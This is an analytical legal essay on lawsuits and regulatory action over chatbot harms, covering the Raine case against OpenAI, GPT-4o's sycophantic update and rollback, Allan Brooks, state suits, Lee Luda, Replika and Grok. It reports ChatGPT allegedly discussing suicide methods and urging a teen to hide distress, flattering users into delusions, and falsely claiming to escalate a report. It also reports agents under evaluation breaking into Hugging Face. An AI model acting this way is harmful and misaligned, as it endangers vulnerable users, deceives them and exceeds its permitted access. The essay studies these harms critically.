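Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it. His parents allege that it discussed methods of suicide with him, urged him to hide his distress from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They say OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that no safeguard ended a conversation or alerted anyone.

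California has two tests for a design defect, and the Raines plead both. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. They argue that nobody expects a homework tool to become a child's confidant and then help him plan his death, or expects its safety features to weaken as a conversation gets longer.

Under the other test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and showing that a safer design was available helps the plaintiff. The Raines point to one that OpenAI had already used. Under the company's 2022 guidelines, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the first Model Spec, under which the model should let users who bring up self-harm "feel heard and understood" and should not "change or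 quit the conversation". A February 2025 revision moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on topics that call for extra care. ChatGPT still refused requests for copyrighted text, so OpenAI knew how to make the model refuse.

This part of the complaint has weaknesses. It dates the end of the refusal rule to May 2024 in one passage and to February 2025 in another. The later rules also told the model not to encourage self-harm and to offer crisis resources. The Raines answer that a model cannot reliably follow those instructions while also being told never to leave the conversation.

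The plaintiffs' better evidence comes from OpenAI's own documents. In the safety report for GPT-5, GPT-4o scored 73.5% at handling requests for self-harm instructions in multi-turn conversations. It had scored 100% on single questions, though the two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty as well as length. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training may degrade over a long exchange.

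A failure-to-warn claim instead depends on whether the maker warned of dangers that it knew about, or could have known about given the science of the time. The Raines allege that OpenAI knew about emotional dependency and weakening safeguards and told neither users nor parents. They must also show that a warning would have changed what they did, and they say that they would have supervised or stopped Adam's use. That is plausible for a parent who saw the warning, but it would be harder to argue for an adult user who was already convinced that the chatbot understood him better than anyone else did.

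The family wants damages for Adam's suffering and their own loss, punitive damages, and the return of his subscription fees. They also want a court order requiring age checks, parental consent, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, prominent warnings about dependency, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Nobody outside OpenAI checked the April rollback, and the audits would provide outside checks in the future. The family does not ask for OpenAI to contact people who used earlier versions. In one passage of the complaint, they ask the court to order the deletion of models built from minors' conversations, which could destroy evidence that other plaintiffs need.

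### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit on 25 November 2025, calling Adam's death a tragedy and denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company cited the more than 100 times the chatbot had directed him to seek help. It also cited his statements to the chatbot that he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used it. In a public statement quoted by PC Gamer, OpenAI said the Raines had selected portions of his chats that needed more context. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

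The causation argument is a serious one, because the family's own complaint quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But California law requires only that the product be a substantial factor in the harm, so an earlier history would not by itself defeat the claim. The 100 referrals are evidence that a safeguard was working, but also that the system had detected the danger and continued the conversation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims of this kind will depend on causation in each case.

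In a filing quoted by Futurism, OpenAI also argues that the harm, to the extent it had any cause, resulted from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Its terms prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. The principle behind this defense is fair, since a manufacturer cannot design against everything a determined user might do. But strict liability covers misuse that the maker could foresee, and OpenAI had written detailed rules for exactly these conversations, so it is hard to call them unforeseeable. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" because it blamed Adam for using ChatGPT as it was built to be used.

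A woman suing OpenAI in Florida claims that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack.

As a further defence, OpenAI's filings in the California proceeding describe ChatGPT as a service. If the judge agrees that it is not a product, the ruling could affect every strict liability claim, and the plaintiffs may have to prove negligence instead.

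### Which GPT-4o was defective?

In the petition that the San Francisco Superior Court granted, the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that all eight cases involve "the same version of that product". The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on a legal blog, warns that the petition is a partisan account. That caution is useful here because, although all eight cases concern GPT-4o, OpenAI made five major updates to the model in its first year, and some of the plaintiffs' injuries occurred before the update that OpenAI withdrew and others after it.

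Adam Raine died 13 days before OpenAI began releasing HH, the update it later rolled back, so HH cannot have harmed him. He had talked to several earlier versions, and in his last two weeks he was probably using GG, the late-March version that OpenAI later restored. The Raines mainly blame the design GPT-4o launched with in May 2024, after what they allege was a single week of safety testing. Shamblin's parents also blame ChatGPT as it was after what *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a bulletin from the law firm McGuireWoods, calls the "upgrade to GPT-4o".

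The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, blur the difference between HH and the version of GPT-4o Adam used when it helps their case. To show that GPT-4o was built to flatter, they quote OpenAI's admission that the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI wrote that about HH, more than two weeks after Adam's death.

A jury cannot tell from the rollback of HH alone whether the versions before and after it were also flawed. OpenAI can argue that it withdrew HH because HH was abnormal, which implies that the others met its standard. The plaintiffs can answer that HH was only an extreme case of a fault in every version, and they have some support, since Altman's complaint about sycophancy covered GG as well. The rollback also has little bearing on the Raines' strongest points. OpenAI traced HH's behaviour partly to a training signal based on thumbs-up clicks,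 which is unrelated to the decision to stop refusing conversations about self-harm.

The rollback is better evidence that OpenAI could replace a version for every user in about a day, and that it knew by the end of April 2025, at the latest, that a flattering model could endanger people's mental health.

### What happened when Allan Brooks complained

That date matters most to people whose trouble began after it. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT. The New York Times reconstructed the episode that August. He began with a question about pi and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He repeatedly asked whether he was deluded, and ChatGPT assured him that he was not. He stopped believing this when he described his discovery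 to Google's Gemini, which replied that it was very unlikely to be real.

HH had gone by then. Brooks was using GPT-4o after the rollback.

Brooks first tried to report the problem through ChatGPT, which falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcript from Brooks and published an analysis in October 2025. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no way to file such a report. Brooks also wrote to the company's support team, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the conversation. He received automated messages and then largely generic replies, with advice on changing his personalisation settings. Adler argued that support staff should have passed the case to the people responsible for safety.

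Adler also ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had built and published before Brooks's conversation began. Each classifier labels messages for a particular trait. In a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages, more than 85% showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was special. These results suggest that OpenAI already had a tool that could have flagged this conversation but was not using it that way, though one conversation chosen because it went badly cannot show how common such episodes were.

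Brooks is suing over design defect, failure to warn and unfair business practices. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the danger of flattery at about the time his conversation started, which makes his claim stronger than the Raines' in one respect. But his claim is weaker in that he alleges a delusional disorder, and product liability law developed around physical injury.

### Duties to warn and recall after a sale

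How a withdrawal affects a lawsuit depends partly on what a seller owes its customers after a sale. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the usual American position in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which courts don't have to follow. No court has applied it to the April 2025 rollback, so what follows about OpenAI is analysis.

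Under section 10, a seller is liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have done so, which means that four conditions hold:

- the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- it can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk;
- it can get the warning to them, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

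A lawnmower maker often fails the second and third conditions because it doesn't know who owns its old machines. OpenAI is much better placed. It knows which accounts were active between 24 and 29 April 2025 and can message each of them. It had also acknowledged the risk in its postmortem. OpenAI's best reply is that the last condition isn't met, because a warning would have gone mostly to people who had not been harmed. It could add that HH had already been withdrawn, although some users might still have been acting on its advice.

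The rule fits the rest of GPT-4o better than it fits HH. OpenAI kept serving the model after learning that flattery was dangerous, and Brooks, Soelberg and others kept using it. A court might not need section 10 in their cases. Because a hosted model stays under its maker's control, each conversation could count as a fresh supply, and the ordinary duty to warn at the time of supply would apply to each one.

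Under Section 11, which is narrower, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation required the recall, or if the seller chose to begin one and carried it out carelessly. Recalls are expensive, and the drafters thought regulators should order them rather than juries. California's standard jury instructions go further and allow a finding of negligence if a reasonable company would have recalled or refitted the product and the defendant did not.

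No government ordered OpenAI to withdraw HH. If a rollback counts as a recall, OpenAI began one voluntarily and so had to carry it out with reasonable care. OpenAI did very well on reach, replacing the version for every user within about a day, which no car maker has done in a recall. Its choice of replacement is easier to attack, because GG was also sycophantic and Brooks could argue that a careful company would have restored an earlier version. An odd side effect of Section 11 is that a company that withdraws nothing voluntarily cannot be liable for a careless withdrawal.

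### Can a jury hear about the fix?

American courts often bar plaintiffs from telling the jury that the company later fixed the product. They worry that companies will delay repairs if repairs count as admissions, and a repair may show only that the company learned something new.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence applies when someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely. The plaintiff cannot use that measure to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The court may admit it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code similarly bars later measures as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct", but does not mention defects.

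The California Supreme Court relied on that gap in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The plaintiff blamed his accident on an aluminium gearbox, and the manufacturer had later switched to a stronger metal. The court let the jury hear about the change because strict liability involves neither negligence nor culpable conduct. It also doubted that admitting such evidence would discourage mass producers from making repairs. It reasoned that a company selling thousands of vehicles would fix a dangerous part anyway to avoid many more accidents and lawsuits. Federal rule-makers took the opposite position in 1997, when they extended Rule 407's limits on such evidence to product defects.

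Both rules cover only measures taken *after* the injury, so whether they apply depends on when each plaintiff was injured. The table applies the rules to four plaintiffs. Its conclusions are analysis, since no judge has yet ruled on these points.

| Plaintiff and court | Harm | Rollback of HH, April 2025 | Retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine, state | 11 April 2025 | Undid a version Adam never used, so perhaps irrelevant | Usable for strict liability, not for negligence |
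| Brooks, state | May 2025 | Came before the harm, so neither rule excludes it | Usable for strict liability, not for negligence |
| Adams's estate, state | 5 August 2025 | Came before the harm, so neither rule excludes it | Usable for strict liability, not for negligence |
| Soelberg's estate, federal | 5 August 2025 | Came before the harm, so neither rule excludes it | Not usable to prove negligence or a defect |

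The last two rows concern the same conversations and the same day. The mother's estate sued in state court and the son's in federal court, so one jury might hear about GPT-4o's retirement as proof of a defect and the other might not. That evidence would carry limited weight anyway, since OpenAI said it was retiring the model because few people still chose it.

*Ault*'s assumption about mass producers fits HH well, because users were mocking the update in public and OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to undo it quickly. The assumption applies less well to the milder flattery that remained, since many paying customers liked it and OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep it.

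OpenAI's written explanations of what went wrong, including its postmortem, are easier to use against it in court than the rollback. Several federal courts have held that Rule 407 protects a repair but not a report on what went wrong, and a plaintiff can generally use a company's own statements against it. The Raines' lawyers have already quoted one of these explanations. A cautious company lawyer could draw the unhelpful lesson that a company should fix the model and say as little as possible. But candour has some value in court, because a company that admits a fault within a week is harder to portray as malicious, and malice is one of the grounds for punitive damages in California.

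### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies to products, and courts have mostly treated software as a service. The leading case on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A Florida mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the app was not a product and that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

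On 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of the mother's claims go ahead. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the court's central reasoning, which was that the boy could not have had the harmful conversations without the alleged flaws in the app's design. The court treated the app as a product only insofar as the claims arose from its design, not from ideas or expressions in it. It also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Because the court was ruling on whether the case could continue, it assumed the mother's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

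The line between design and expression is hard to draw for a flattering chatbot, because each compliment is a piece of text but the tendency to flatter comes from training. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, interprets the ruling as covering how a system works, including its default settings and missing safeguards, rather than what individual messages express. OpenAI's postmortem helps the plaintiffs on this point because it attributed the sycophancy to how the company had combined its reward signals, which sounds very much like design.

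Other courts have disagreed about whether similar technology counts as a product. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) contrasts two rulings from 2023. A California state court found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product" and dismissed a negligent design claim. A federal court in the same state, handling claims that social media had addicted teenagers, refused to classify whole platforms and looked at each feature separately. Neither ruling concerned a chatbot. The European Union's new liability directive avoids this dispute by expressly treating software as a product. OpenAI might also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, but that law seems a poor fit for text that OpenAI's own model wrote.

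National Law Review raises another difficulty for plaintiffs. A design claim often depends on showing a workable alternative, and nobody can point to the line of code that made a model produce a particular sentence. The article quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. But if a company keeps several versions of a model, plaintiffs may be able to use one of them as the alternative design. OpenAI went back to an earlier GPT-4o in a day, and later replaced it with GPT-5, which Stanford psychiatrists found validated delusions less. Plaintiffs would still have to show that the alternative was available when they were harmed.

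### The states sue

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had done so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, alleging that it told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite suicides, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice, and describe the sycophancy of some models as a way to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, after agents under evaluation broke into the AI platform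 Hugging Face that summer.

A deception case largely avoids the problem of proving which version of the model someone was using, because a state attorney general can generally sue over misleading claims without proving that a particular person was injured. The states need to show what OpenAI said about safety and what it knew at the time. OpenAI could cite its statements of April and May 2025 as proof that it disclosed a fault promptly, while the states could cite them as proof that it knew of a danger and continued to advertise a safe product.

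State suits help the people who were harmed only indirectly, if at all. States typically seek civil penalties, which go to the state, and court orders that change how a company behaves. Some also recover money for consumers, but usually only what they paid for the product. The families' claims for their losses remain in the private cases, most of which are before Judge Schulman.

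## Two companion chatbots: Lee Luda and Replika

Lee Luda and Replika are companion chatbots, which people use mainly for company. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, suspended Lee Luda in January 2021 after it produced hateful replies and leaked details from private messages. The families suing OpenAI are still waiting for a ruling, but a South Korean court has already ordered Scatter Lab to pay people for the way it used the messages, though not for the hateful replies. Two years after the suspension, the American company Luka removed a feature from Replika, then gave the old version back to some of the users who missed it.

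### A chatbot made of private messages

Lee Luda, or "Iruda", had the persona of a 20-year-old university student. Scatter Lab launched it in December 2020 on Facebook Messenger, where it attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Users soon complained of vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist replies.

Scatter Lab built Lee Luda from conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular South Korean messaging app. People had uploaded these chats to two of the company's other apps, Text At and Science of Love, to learn how a friend or partner felt about them. The company used the chats to develop and run Lee Luda from February 2020 to January 2021.

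Using the messages to run the chatbot was more dangerous. Lee Luda drew its replies from a database that contained messages real people had written. The law firm Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021) explains that Scatter Lab had not pseudonymised these messages, meaning it had not removed or replaced details that identified people. If a stored message included somebody's name or address, a stranger could receive it as a reply.

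It also takes only one participant to upload a conversation, so the others may never have heard of Science of Love, let alone agreed to its terms. Verdict reports that the data included information on 200,000 children under 14 and that training data containing names ended up on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

Scatter Lab suspended Lee Luda about three weeks after launch. It apologised for the discriminatory remarks, said they did not reflect the company's views, and compared the chatbot to a child still learning to talk. The comparison explains little, since Scatter Lab had chosen the messages, stored them and used them in a public chatbot. The company soon promised to delete both the reply database and the dialogue model once the privacy regulator had finished investigating. The delay was sensible because the regulator needed the evidence.

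Scatter Lab relaunched a rebuilt version of Lee Luda in 2022. The company said the new version's replies came from sentences written by its staff or generated by AI, so the chatbot would no longer repeat texts that strangers had sent to their friends. This fixed the product for future users and for people whose messages had been in the old database, but it did not compensate anyone.

### The fine and the users' suit

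South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened its investigation on 12 January 2021 and announced its decision on 28 April. Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* reports that the commission found eight violations, imposed penalties of 55.5 million and 47.8 million won, and ordered Scatter Lab to correct its practices. The penalties totaled about $92,900, or roughly 15 US cents for each of the around 600,000 people whose data the company had used. None of the money went to those people.

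The regulator's two main objections were to the unprotected reply database and to the way Scatter Lab obtained consent. The company had told users of its apps that it might use their data for "new service development", which the regulator found too vague to count as lawful consent. A person who uploads a chat to find out whether a boyfriend is losing interest would not guess from those words that a chatbot might later send parts of it to strangers.

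People whose messages Scatter Lab had used began organising a lawsuit during the investigation. By the evening of 21 January 2021, 286 people had applied to join through an online platform for joint lawsuits, and about 300 were due to take part at first, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*.

The plaintiffs waited more than four years for a ruling. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court found that Scatter Lab had used roughly 9.4 billion lines of conversation without clear and meaningful consent. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data well enough and that training a chatbot was "scientific research", for which Korean law does not require consent.

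The court awarded affected users between 100,000 won (then about $73) and 400,000 won each, according to *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025). Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July. The total was small mostly because few people sued. Even if 300 plaintiffs had all received the highest award, it would have been 120 million won, only slightly more than the fine. If all 600,000 people had received the lowest award, Scatter Lab would have owed 60 billion won, or about $44 million.

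### Why privacy law paid and the insults did not

The hateful replies had caused the public outcry, but suing over them would have been difficult. South Korea's product liability law covers manufactured goods that damage someone's life, body or property. A chatbot's racist reply usually damages none of these, and it is debatable whether software counts as a manufactured good. Many replies also insulted whole groups, which makes it hard for any one member to prove a personal loss. A user who read such a reply could close the app and had probably paid nothing to use it.

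The privacy claim avoided these problems. Scatter Lab had wronged each plaintiff as soon as it used their messages without valid consent, so no plaintiff had to prove that the chatbot had repeated a particular message to a particular stranger. The company's own apps had collected the chats, which helped establish whose data it held. Korean law also requires the company to prove that it was not at fault.

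This route to compensation is narrow, however, because it depends on how the company obtained its training data and little on how the chatbot behaves. If Scatter Lab had obtained proper consent and pseudonymised the messages, the plaintiffs would have had no such claim, even if Lee Luda had been just as abusive. Scatter Lab would have owed them much the same compensation for using their messages to build a polite chatbot.

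South Korea is also making it easier to train AI on personal data without consent. According to 방 (2026), in *[디엘지 law 인사이트] 개인정보를 활용한 AI 학습, 반드시 동의가 필요할까?*, a company can already reuse personal data for a purpose reasonably related to the original one. It must consider whether people could have expected the new use, whether that use would unfairly harm them, and what safeguards it has. The regulator gives the example of a company that uses conversations with its AI service to improve that service, tells users it does this, and lets them opt out.

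An amendment that takes effect on 9 March 2027 goes further by allowing companies to develop AI with personal data they lawfully collected for another purpose, if anonymised or pseudonymised data would not work well enough. The regulator must approve each case, and the project must serve a public or social interest, or protect the interests of individuals, with very little risk of unfair harm to them.

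Lee Luda would probably not have qualified under either rule. A chatbot that talks to strangers has little to do with an app that analyses relationships, and Scatter Lab had neither proper safeguards nor the regulator's approval. But a more careful company could get approval for similar training. If its chatbot then insulted people, they could not seek compensation for lack of consent, and would face the difficulties of a claim about the chatbot's behaviour.

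### Deleting a model as a legal remedy

Scatter Lab promised to delete its model, but a regulator can also order a company to do so. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, first used this remedy in 2019 against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces how it developed. The FTC had accused Cambridge Analytica of harvesting personal information from Facebook users after telling them it would collect nothing that identified them. The company then used the information to train algorithms to target political and commercial advertisements. The FTC ordered it to delete the information and any "algorithms or equations" derived even partly from that information.

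A second order, in 2021, concerned Everalbum, which stored people's photos through its app and used them to train a face recognition system. The FTC accused the company of misleading users about whether they could keep their photos out of this training, and of keeping photos after users deactivated their accounts. It ordered Everalbum to delete the photos and every model it had developed with them.

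Deleting only the data would have let both companies keep the benefit of using it, because a trained model keeps working after its training data is deleted. In 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent, but let it keep its algorithms. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, objected that the fine did not remove the value the data had added to YouTube's predictions. Models can also memorise parts of their training data and reproduce them word for word, so deleting a model may prevent further leaks.

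Wilf-Townsend's main worry is that the remedy need not be proportionate to the violation. Suppose a company spends $100 million on training a model, as training a leading model can cost, and one document in a million was unlawful. Under the FTC's wording, the company would have to destroy the whole model, even if those documents had made no difference to how it worked. The threat of deletion could also let a small claim put the whole company at risk. When he wrote, no court had ruled on the remedy. He wants courts to consider how blameworthy the company was, how much deletion would harm each side and outsiders, and whether a narrower order would work.

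Lee Luda would have been a good candidate for deletion on those criteria. Misused messages were central to the model and supplied its replies, the consent was plainly inadequate, and few people had used the chatbot long enough to rely on it. The case would be much weaker for a general model that contains a trace of unlawful data and that millions of people use at work.

Deletion stops the company from using the harmed people's messages in that model. It doesn't bring them compensation or notice that their messages were involved, and it doesn't retrieve what strangers have already read. Anyone may have copied the files that reached GitHub, as with published weights. And because the FTC's orders target improperly obtained data, they offer little to someone harmed by a model that its maker trained lawfully but badly. The Raines can ask for deletion only because they also object to OpenAI's use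 of minors' conversations.

Deletion can also hurt innocent users who have come to depend on the model. Lee Luda was available too briefly for this to matter much, but people had been confiding in Replika for years.

### Italy blocks Replika and Luka changes it

Replika lets users create a "virtual friend" and choose whether it acts as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Luka promotes it as a way to improve mood, calm anxiety and learn to manage stress.

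On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, urgently ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of Replika users in Italy. *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (Garante privacy, 2023) drew on journalists' tests in which the app had given children wholly unsuitable replies. The Garante also found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and that it didn't block users who said they were underage. The app stores rated Replika for people over 17, but Luka's terms allowed teenagers from 13 to use it with a parent's permission.

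The Garante also worried about emotionally vulnerable adults, because an app that tries to change a person's mood may increase the risks to someone already fragile. But its legal powers concerned data. It objected that Luka's privacy policy did not explain how the company used children's information, and that Luka could not rely on a contract with children who were legally unable to make one. Since Luka had no means of telling children from adults, the Garante applied the order to everyone in Italy. Privacy law was again the available tool for a problem that was largely about a chatbot's behaviour, though this time the result was a ban instead of compensation.

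Luka blocked the app in Italy. In the same month, it removed erotic role-play, the sexual conversations that some users had with their companions, for users elsewhere too. The Garante's order covered only Italy, so it did not require this change. Companions that users had talked to for months or years now turned them away or changed the subject.

Many Replika users were distraught, as some ChatGPT users later were when they lost GPT-4o. The best-known study of the episode is *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and three colleagues. They examined users' online posts and ran experiments to test their interpretation. After the update, users tended to feel that their companion was no longer the same individual. Those who felt this more strongly were more likely to mourn the old companion and to value the new one less. The researchers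 also found that users of companion apps felt closer to their AI companion than to their best human friend.

This evidence explains the grief better than it measures how common it was, because people who post about an app are often its most committed users, and those who didn't mind the change had little reason to write about it. If people grieve because their companion seems to have become someone else, an apology or a more capable replacement will not help much, because they want the old companion back.

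### Who got the old Replika back

Luka had kept the earlier version and could restore it. In late March 2023, after about seven weeks, its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, acknowledged that some users had lost a relationship because of the update. She let people who had joined before 1 February return to the version from the end of January. In a letter of 31 March, which Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) summarises, Luka told the regulator that it now limited sexual and other adult conversations to users who had been active on 1 February 2023.

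For a user who missed a particular companion, this was a better remedy than money. It returned what the user had lost, and nobody had to put a price on the relationship or prove how much its loss had hurt. It also cost Luka little, and the company had an obvious interest in keeping its most devoted customers. But it could not make up for the seven weeks, which may have been hard for people who had relied on the app to manage their anxiety.

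The cut-off date was a reasonable way to identify people who had lost something, since nobody who joined later could have grown attached to the old version. In August 2025, OpenAI restored GPT-4o only to paying subscribers, which was a less accurate way to identify such people because free users may have been just as attached to it.

But the date was a poor way to protect children. According to the Garante, Luka had no age checks on 2 February 2023, so everyone who qualified for the old version had joined without one. Luka then added an age gate to its registration pages, but this screened only new users, who could not have sexual conversations anyway. For existing users, it planned to use software that looked for signs in a conversation that someone was under 18, and to block those users until they proved their age. A teenager who had joined in January and gave no such sign could therefore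 have got the adult version back.

The restoration did not help adults in Italy, where Replika was still blocked. In June 2023 Luka proposed to the Garante a free version for Italian users and a paid one that would include romantic but not sexual conversation, with the payment card as an additional age check. Under this plan, Italians who had used Replika since 2021 would get back only part of what they had lost, though they had lost as much as Americans who had used it that long.

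Restoring the old version therefore benefited Luka and its established adult users outside Italy. It did nothing for the children the Garante had set out to protect or for anyone the old version had harmed, and it may have brought the harm back for some vulnerable users. A company that relies on complaints is likely to miss these people, because users who want a version back will ask for it loudly, while a child who received a sexual message may tell nobody.

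### The Italian fine

The Garante checked Luka's repairs, but no outside body did the same for OpenAI's rollback. On 22 June 2023, the Garante agreed to suspend the block if Luka met six conditions. These included a clearer privacy policy, an age gate, an easy way for users to have their data deleted, and a way to report inappropriate replies. Luka also had to stop children whom the app had refused from entering a different date of birth, so it introduced a 24-hour wait. On 14 July, Luka reported that it had met all six conditions.

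On 10 April 2025 the Garante decided to fine Luka €5 million, and it announced the fine the following month. Its press release, *AI*, explains that when it blocked the app, Luka had identified no proper legal basis for using people's data, had given users an inadequate privacy policy and had made no attempt to verify their ages. Technical tests also showed that the age checks still had several faults two years after Luka had promised to improve them. Without those tests, the public would have had only Luka's assurance that the repair worked.

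The Garante opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model. Luka had already told the regulator that it refined the model with users' reactions to messages, such as "love" or "funny", and with their ratings of whole conversations. This feedback resembles the thumbs-up signal that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, and it may carry a greater risk in a product that people use for affection. The Garante asked how Luka protected and anonymised the data, but not whether such training made the companion manipulative.

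Luka has appealed against the fine, and a ruling in another case may help it. On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the Garante's 2024 order against OpenAI. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) notes that the judges decided the case on jurisdiction alone and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under European data protection law, a company answers chiefly to the regulator in the member state where it has its main European base. Luka at first told the Garante that its only base in the European Union was in the Netherlands, so it may try a similar argument.

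Even if the fine is upheld, it will not compensate Replika's users. The Garante ordered Luka to make its data handling lawful, which may protect future users. An Italian parent whose child received sexual messages in 2022 would have to sue Luka separately to be compensated.

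## xAI's Grok: public apologies and harm to people who were not users

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. People can talk to it privately, but it also has an account on Musk's social network X, where it replies in public to users who tag it. In May and July 2025 this account posted racial conspiracy theories and then praise for Adolf Hitler, and xAI blamed changes to the bot's instructions both times. Around New Year 2026, users had Grok turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexual images. OpenAI and Luka could have contacted the users of a faulty version because those users had accounts. Grok could harm the people in the photographs even if they had never used it, or X. (xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and has taken the name SpaceX Super Intelligence.)

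### The unauthorised change of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. Two days later, xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could examine each change. It also promised new checks, because whoever edited the prompt had got round the existing review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

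*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company did not identify the person or disclose how they had changed the bot. xAI also did not say whether the same change caused Grok's remarks doubting the Holocaust's death toll, which The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes. xAI had given a similar excuse in February, after Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Two unauthorised changes in about three months suggest that xAI had poor control over who could edit the prompt, and the company was responsible for that control whoever made the edits.

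Publishing the prompts was still useful because outsiders could read them without trusting xAI. But other software can add instructions before the text reaches the model, and those instructions might not appear in the public file.

### Sixteen hours in July

On 8 July 2025, a few days after Musk announced a significant improvement to Grok, the bot praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI froze Grok's X account that evening but kept the private chatbot available, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* reports that xAI also deleted the offensive posts.

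xAI apologised late that Friday and blamed an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot". Code in that position assembles what the model receives, such as its instructions, the earlier posts in a thread and the user's question. The update had reintroduced old instructions and was live for 16 hours. To find which of them mattered, xAI ran ablations, meaning that it removed parts of the instructions and checked whether the behaviour changed. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines that it identified:

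- one told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct";
- one told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response;
- one told it to reply like a human, keep things engaging and avoid repeating what the post already said.

In a thread full of extremist posts, the first line would make the model less likely to hold back, and the second would push it to match those posts. This explanation is plausible and more precise than most companies give for a fault. xAI also left the private chatbot running, which fits its claim that the problem was confined to the bot on X.

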